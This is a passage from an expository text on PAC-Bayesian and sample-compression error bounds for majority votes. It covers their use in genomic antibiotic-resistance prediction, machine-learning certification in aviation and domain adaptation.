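The value of μ controls how much the vote can rely on a few voters. No voter's net weight can exceed 1/n in absolute value, so a high mean margin is possible only if many voters contribute. The first step also removes the KL term from the guarantee. The gap between training risk and true risk is the same size for a voter and its negation, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't loosen the bound.

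Germain and colleagues tested MinCq on 45 tasks, each of which was to tell two MNIST digits apart after training on 500 examples. With decision stumps as voters, they estimated a 99% probability that MinCq is better than AdaBoost. With kernel voters, each of which measures how similar an input is to one training example, they estimated an 88% probability that MinCq is better than an SVM with the same kernel (sign-test p-value of 0.01). Neither comparison showed a significant difference on a broader collection of standard data sets. In that collection, MinCq with kernels had a lower test error than the SVM on Cylinder (0.204 against 0.233) but a higher one on Car (0.074 against 0.032).

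### A good vote without a useful guarantee

MinCq minimises the C-bound's value on the training data, but the guarantee on its true value can be vacuous. For kernel voters, which depend on the training data, the group derived a guarantee using sample compression. This guarantee subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the mean margin. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.21. In the experiments with kernels, the mean margin was never above 0.01, so the subtraction leaves nothing and the guarantee is vacuous. With a mean margin of 0.01, the bound would drop below 1 only with more than 280,000 examples.

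Data sets of that size are also a problem for MinCq because it needs a table with an entry for every pair of voters. With one kernel voter per training example, 60,000 examples would require 3.6 billion entries.

### Bounds that are easier to estimate

In 2020, Masegosa and colleagues proposed a bound that uses only the joint error e. If a vote errs on an example, voters with at least half the weight err on it, so two voters drawn independently both err with probability at least 1/4. The vote's risk is therefore at most 4e. If the true values are known and R is at most d, this bound is never tighter than the C-bound. With R = 0.4 and d = 0.45, it gives 0.7, while the C-bound gives 0.6.

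The advantage is that there is no small denominator to magnify estimation errors. In the example with 1,000 training examples, the joint error on the training data is 0.10. The kl form limits its true value to about 0.164, so the guarantee on the vote is 0.654, slightly better than the 0.679 and 0.660 from the C-bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a looser version that is easier to minimise. With eₛ for the joint error on the training data, it states that

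R(B) ≤ 4 · [eₛ/(1 − λ/2) + (2·KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(λ(1 − λ/2)m)].

It holds for every λ between 0 and 2 at once, so a learner can adjust λ and the weights together.

In 2021, Viallard, Germain and colleagues returned to the C-bound with algorithms that directly minimise a PAC-Bayesian guarantee on it, which the Laval group had tried without success. Unlike MinCq's votes, a vote trained this way comes with the guarantee that its algorithm minimised.

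*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* refines the factor of two in another way. The Gibbs classifier can err on examples where the vote is right, and the factor of two does not account for those errors. Suppose R = 0.4 and, on examples where the vote is right, voters with 35% of the weight err on average. Where the vote errs, the Gibbs classifier errs at least half the time, so the vote's risk is at most (0.40 − 0.35)/(0.50 − 0.35), or about 0.33. A guarantee from data requires a separate bound on each of the three quantities, with δ divided among them.

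### Drawing a whole vote at random

All these bounds limit the vote's risk indirectly, using the errors of its members. Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021) applied PAC-Bayesian theory to the votes themselves, with a prior and posterior over complete sets of weights. Each prediction uses a majority vote drawn at random from the posterior. The kl form then bounds the average risk of these votes directly, with no factor of two or four. For two classes and a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that add up to 1, the average training risk has an exact formula that a learner can minimise.

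Predictions are still random, however, which would be hard to accept in a medical diagnosis, for instance. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* solves this by drawing one vote after training and using it for every prediction. The guarantee applies to that vote, with 95% confidence over the training data and the draw. It replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of how many times more likely the drawn weights are under the posterior than under the prior.

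The same 2026 paper compares these methods on 15 data sets, with ten runs on each. Each cell below gives the average test error, then the average bound on the true risk at 95% confidence. For MNIST and Protein, which have more than two classes, the bounds in the last column apply to the average risk of two votes, each trained on a different half of the data.

| Data set | Twice the Gibbs risk | Four times the joint error | Random votes | One fixed vote |
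|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.046; 0.123 | 0.046; 0.210 | 0.013; 0.047 | 0.019; 0.060 |
| MNIST (ten digits) | 0.224; 0.472 | 0.143; 0.448 | 0.149; 0.159 | 0.148; 0.160 |
| Protein | 0.544; 1.126 | 0.635; 1.386 | 0.548; 0.590 | 0.554; 0.592 |
| Adult | 0.221; 0.469 | 0.170; 0.533 | 0.223; 0.248 | 0.241; 0.268 |

The fixed votes had tighter bounds than both older methods on all 15 data sets, and their bounds were usually only slightly looser than those of the random votes. On MNIST, the bound of 0.160 is close to a test-set bound, which would be about 0.153 given the error rate of 0.148 on the 14,000 test images.

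The comparison leaves out the C-bound because the available algorithms for minimising it handle only two classes and don't scale easily to large data sets. It therefore doesn't show whether minimising the C-bound directly would be competitive with the newer methods.

The results again show that a better bound need not mean a better classifier. Minimising the joint-error bound gave a looser guarantee than minimising twice the Gibbs risk on 12 of the 15 data sets, but a lower test error on 10. The most extreme case is Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The fixed votes had a test error of 0.241 in every run, which is about the share of people in the data who earn that much, so they apparently predicted a low income for everyone. Their bound of 0.268 was still half that of the joint-error method, whose votes had a test error of only 0.17.

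## What a guarantee covers in use: antibiotic resistance and aircraft software

A doctor choosing an antibiotic wants to know which drugs the infecting bacterium resists. In *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees* (2019), Drouin, Letarte and colleagues, including Laviolette and Marchand, trained classifiers to predict this from the bacterium's genome. They also derived an error bound for each classifier.

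The data came from a public database of bacterial genomes with known resistance. The group built 107 data sets, each pairing one species with one antibiotic, covering 12 species and 56 antibiotics. They described each genome by the strings of 31 nucleotides (DNA letters) it contains. For *E. coli* and the drug amoxicillin/clavulanic acid, this gave 1,524 genomes and 48 million different strings. With so many strings and so few genomes, a learner can easily find a string that fits the training data by luck.

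Each classifier combines a few rules, each of which checks whether one string is present or absent. A set covering machine joins the rules with AND or with OR, while a decision tree arranges them in branches. The group trained the models on 80% of each data set, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Accuracy was above 80% for 95% of the models, above 90% for 75% and above 95% for 45%. The short rules were also about as accurate as much larger models. For gentamicin resistance in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, the set covering machine was right 95.0% of the time with about four strings, and a sparse logistic regression was right 95.2% of the time with about 7,600.

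### Sample compression

The bounds in this study come from sample compression, a theory that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth began in 1986. If a few training examples and a short message are enough to rebuild a classifier, the remaining examples can serve as a test of it. Sample compression is distinct from PAC-Bayesian theory, although Laviolette and Marchand combined the two in work from 2005 to 2007.

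Suppose the classifier h can be rebuilt from z of the m training examples, called the compression set, and a message σ. It makes r errors on the other m − z examples. Fix in advance which examples form the compression set, what the message is and which r examples h gets wrong. The probability that h is right on all the others is then at most (1 − R(h))^(m−z−r), which is tiny if the true risk R(h) is large. The learner made these choices after seeing the data, so a union bound has to divide δ among all the choices it could have made. Solving for the true risk gives the general bound in the supplement by Drouin and colleagues, which Marchand and Marina Sokolova had published in 2005:

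R(h) ≤ 1 − exp(−K/(m − z − r)), where

K = ln(m choose z) + ln(m − z choose r) + ln(1/P(σ)) + ln(1/(ζ(z)·ζ(r)·δ)).

P(σ) is a weight fixed for each possible message once the compression set is given. The function ζ(a) = 6/(π²(a + 1)²) sums to 1 over the whole numbers from 0 and gives a larger share of δ to small compression sets and low error counts. The bound applies to a single deterministic classifier, so it doesn't need to be doubled.

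For the genomic rules, the compression set is a few genomes that contain every string in the model. The message only has to specify a position in those genomes and whether the rule checks for presence or absence. If the genomes have N nucleotides in total, each rule adds ln(2N) to K, which is about 15.5 for a single *Staphylococcus aureus* genome of 2.8 million nucleotides. Choosing from all 4^31 possible strings would add about 43.7. The length of the strings doesn't appear in the bound, which is why the huge number of features loosens it so little.

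### How tight the bound is, and what it was good for

Methicillin resistance in *S. aureus* is one of the easier cases. The set covering machine needed a single rule and had a test error of 0.013. With 1,274 training genomes, one genome in the compression set, and the same error rate in training (17 errors), the formula gives a bound of 0.094 at 95% confidence, about seven times the measured error. A test-set bound calculated from the four errors on the other 319 genomes would be 0.028.

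Most of that gap comes from the errors. Listing which 17 genomes the rule gets wrong accounts for 88 of the 124 units in K, and the proof doesn't account for how unlikely those errors would be if the true risk were small. More data can't fully fix this. At a training risk of 0.013 the bound never falls below 0.068, and at 0.18, roughly the test error for *E. coli* and amoxicillin/clavulanic acid, it never falls below 0.44. Drouin and colleagues call their guarantees strong, which is fair given the number of features, but the guarantees are too loose to be reassuring for the harder data sets.

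The group found the bound more useful for choosing between models trained with different settings, such as the maximum number of rules or how heavily to prune a tree. For this purpose, the bound only has to rank the models correctly. Ten-fold cross-validation trains the model ten times for each setting, whereas the bound needs one training run and no held-out data. The table compares the two methods for the set covering machine. Each cell gives the test accuracy, then the average number of rules.

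| Data set (genomes) | Chosen by the bound | Chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae*, gentamicin (2,107) | 0.950; 3.9 | 0.953; 7.9 |
| *S. aureus*, methicillin (1,593) | 0.987; 1.0 | 0.987; 1.9 |
| *Acinetobacter baumannii*, imipenem (499) | 0.849; 2.7 | 0.857; 10.6 |
| *Salmonella enterica*, ampicillin (347) | 0.881; 1.4 | 0.920; 5.5 |

On most of the group's 12 benchmark data sets, using the bound gave shorter models with little or no loss of accuracy. The *Salmonella* row, which is from outside that benchmark, is a case where the bound was too cautious, much as the KL term was for linear classifiers. With only 155 genomes of *A. baumannii* and the drug ampicillin/sulbactam, pruning with the bound reduced the decision trees to a single rule. These trees were 75.2% accurate, barely better than always answering "resistant" (74.8%). Trees pruned by cross-validation kept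 about seven rules and were 81.0% accurate.

### A low average error can hide the dangerous errors

The bound limits the share of all isolates (bacterial samples) that a classifier gets wrong. For piperacillin/tazobactam and *E. coli*, the set covering machine was right 93.2% of the time but recognised only 9.5% of the resistant isolates. About 93% of the isolates in this data set are susceptible, so a classifier can score well by calling almost every isolate susceptible. A doctor who relied on the set covering machine would give the drug to about nine in ten patients whose infections resist it.

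A laboratory could ask for a separate guarantee on resistant isolates, but that guarantee would rest on about 100 genomes instead of 1,461. It would also be an average over those isolates, so it could still hold even if the model misclassified a rare resistant strain.

### Two genes, one cause

One of the models predicts whether *K. pneumoniae* resists meropenem, an antibiotic for serious infections. Part of the model checks for a DNA string that the learning algorithm selected from 1,497 equally good candidates. Together, the candidates cover two neighbouring genes, *blaNDM-1* and *bleMBL*. *blaNDM-1* encodes an enzyme that breaks down drugs like meropenem. *bleMBL* protects bacteria against bleomycin, a cancer drug, but not against meropenem. Bacteria that carry one gene generally carry the other.

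A rule that checks for *bleMBL* and one that checks for *blaNDM-1* make the same training errors and take equally long to describe, so they get the same bound. This is appropriate as long as the two genes occur together. If a strain spreads that has lost *blaNDM-1* but kept *bleMBL*, the *bleMBL* rule will raise false alarms while the other keeps working. A microbiologist who reads the rules can predict this from what the genes do.

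Doctors use kanamycin, a second-line drug, to treat tuberculosis when the standard drugs fail. In one branch, the decision tree for kanamycin resistance predicts resistance only if the genome also contains a certain string in *pncA*, a gene associated with resistance to a first-line drug. This condition makes the tree more accurate, but it probably reflects which patients receive kanamycin more than how the bacterium survives it, so the rule could fail if doctors began prescribing kanamycin earlier.

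Reading the rules also has limits. Some models use genes that nobody had previously linked to resistance, and an expert has little to check those rules against until someone does the laboratory work. Drouin and colleagues also mention that models can pick up population structure, meaning family relationships among the bacteria. Random splits put close relatives in both the training and the test data, so neither the test error nor the bound would necessarily reveal that a model had done this.

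### Certification "beyond all doubt"

Laviolette had long worked on models that people can read. Université Laval's profile of his *Chaire de recherche industrielle CRSNG — Intact Corporation financière*, an insurance research chair that began in 2018, lists interpretable rule-based models among the chair's aims. In 2020 he became scientific lead of DEEL-Québec (DEpendable & Explainable Learning), a project on machine learning for aircraft. It had $7.5 million, four industrial partners (Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Textron Canada) and 20 research teams from five universities.

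When Université Laval announced the project, he said the aim was to be able to certify "hors de tout doute" (beyond all doubt) that an AI will do what it should, within the setting for which it was built. A PAC-Bayesian bound is similarly limited to the setting that produced the data, but it doesn't remove all doubt, because it can fail with probability δ and still permits errors when it holds.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. Suppose an aircraft component may err at most once in a million uses. Even if it makes no errors in testing, a test-set bound at 95% confidence needs about 3 million independent examples. The kl form of the PAC-Bayesian bound needs about 11 million in its best case, with no training errors and a posterior equal to the prior. For an error rate of one in a billion, the test set would need about 3 billion examples.

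To reach this goal, Laviolette proposed interpretability, robustness and privacy by design rather than error bounds. He said the project would also try to adapt certification methods from traditional software. An inspector can check the rules a programmer writes against a specification, but a learned system has no such written rules. He argued that learned systems are of limited use wherever lives are at stake because people can't explain or certify them.

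### What the certification review found

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), the DEEL researchers, including Laviolette, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. They sorted the papers into six themes: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. They defined certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Only 14 of the papers directly proposed a way to certify machine learning, and the researchers concluded that no method for doing so yet existed.

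The review's main text mentions PAC-Bayesian bounds once, in a sentence about training Gaussian processes to be robust. This is weak evidence about the bounds themselves, because the reviewers searched for papers on safety and certification in transport and excluded work that only improved accuracy. Still, the review was co-authored by one of the field's leading theorists, and it gave generalisation bounds almost no part in certification.

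Most of the formal guarantees it does discuss are of another type. Reluplex, a verification program, takes a neural network and a region of possible inputs, and either proves that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output or finds one that does. Researchers have applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Other methods limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. These proofs cover every input in the region and involve no δ.

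The computation needed for a formal proof can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and engineers can verify only properties that they can write down precisely. They can easily define "a small change in the pixels", but nobody has a formula for "contains a pedestrian". Proving that a classifier is stable also doesn't show that it is correct, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable. An error bound uses labelled examples instead of a written specification, so it can address correctness where no such specification exists.

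*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes combining both kinds of evidence. Engineers would compute a generalisation bound for the learned component and use it in the hazard analysis of the whole system. If the bound were too high, they would continue training with more data, especially edge cases and near misses. But a data set with extra edge cases no longer represents ordinary operation, so a bound computed on it limits the error on that mixture. Engineers would also have to divide δ among repeated attempts. According to the paper, bounds for deep learning were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

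### Aviation standards in 2026

Aviation's standards bodies are writing requirements for the development process. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why the industry can't rely on existing standards for machine learning. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) described the core of a new standard and compared its objectives with existing guidance, including a DEEL white paper. Only three of the documents they examined covered more than half the objectives.

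The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for the companion documents, which are the supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is moving towards requirements for specific domains.

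### When the data change

A hospital may use a classifier that another hospital trained, and bacteria evolve after the training, so the new data may differ from the training data. Laviolette studied this problem, called domain adaptation, with Germain, Amaury Habrard and Emilie Morvant. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where the learner has labelled examples from a source setting but only unlabelled ones from the target setting, where it will make its predictions.

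Their analysis starts from the fact that the Gibbs risk is half the disagreement d plus the joint error e. Comparing this sum in the two settings gives

R_target(G) ≤ R_source(G) + ½·|d_target − d_source| + λ, where λ = |e_target − e_source|.

The learner can estimate the source risk from its labelled examples, and both disagreements without labels. But λ contains the joint error in the target setting, which requires target labels. Germain and colleagues therefore assume that λ is small and leave it out when they train. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that nobody can estimate or control this term without target labels.

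That is a strong assumption. Suppose the source risk is 0.15 and the disagreement is 0.20 in both settings. The unlabelled data then show no change, and the bound with λ = 0 is 0.15. But a disagreement of 0.20 is compatible with any Gibbs risk from about 0.11 to 0.89, because voters can agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, took a different approach, which leaves the target disagreement as it is and scales up the source's joint error. In its simplest form, the bound is

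R_target(G) ≤ ½·d_target + β·e_source + η.

Here β is the largest factor by which any kind of labelled example becomes more common in the target setting. The term η covers examples that never occur in the source, and is at most their share of the target data. The learner can estimate d_target and e_source but has to make assumptions about β and η. Unlike λ, β and η don't depend on the posterior, so they describe the change in setting and stay the same whichever vote the learner chooses.

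In the same example, e_source is 0.05. If nothing changes, β is 1, η is 0 and the bound is 0.15, which equals the source risk. With β = 3 and η = 0.02, the bound rises to 0.27. Now suppose that strains with *bleMBL* but without *blaNDM-1* go from 0.1% of isolates to 5%, while everything else keeps its relative frequency. Then β is 50 and the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Another version of the bound averages the squares of these factors rather than taking the largest. It gives 0.51 for the Gibbs risk, but this must be doubled to bound the risk of the majority vote, and the result is again above 1. If the source had no such strains, they would count towards η instead.

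Unlabelled data can help with β and η only when the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same label probabilities. A learner can then estimate both terms by comparing how common the inputs are in the two settings. But unlabelled data can't confirm that the label probabilities have stayed the same, and the comparison is difficult with millions of features. The group's own learning algorithm treats β as a setting to tune. This can produce a good classifier, but a tuned β doesn't measure the real change, so the resulting figure isn't a guarantee.

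An engineer could also try to keep η small with a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a human or a simpler backup system. Tambon and colleagues discuss such detectors, but found no guarantees on how many unfamiliar inputs go undetected.

Labels from the new setting make these assumptions unnecessary. If the second hospital tests 100 randomly chosen isolates of its own and the vote gets 15 of them wrong, a test-set bound puts the vote's true risk there at no more than about 0.22, with 95% confidence.
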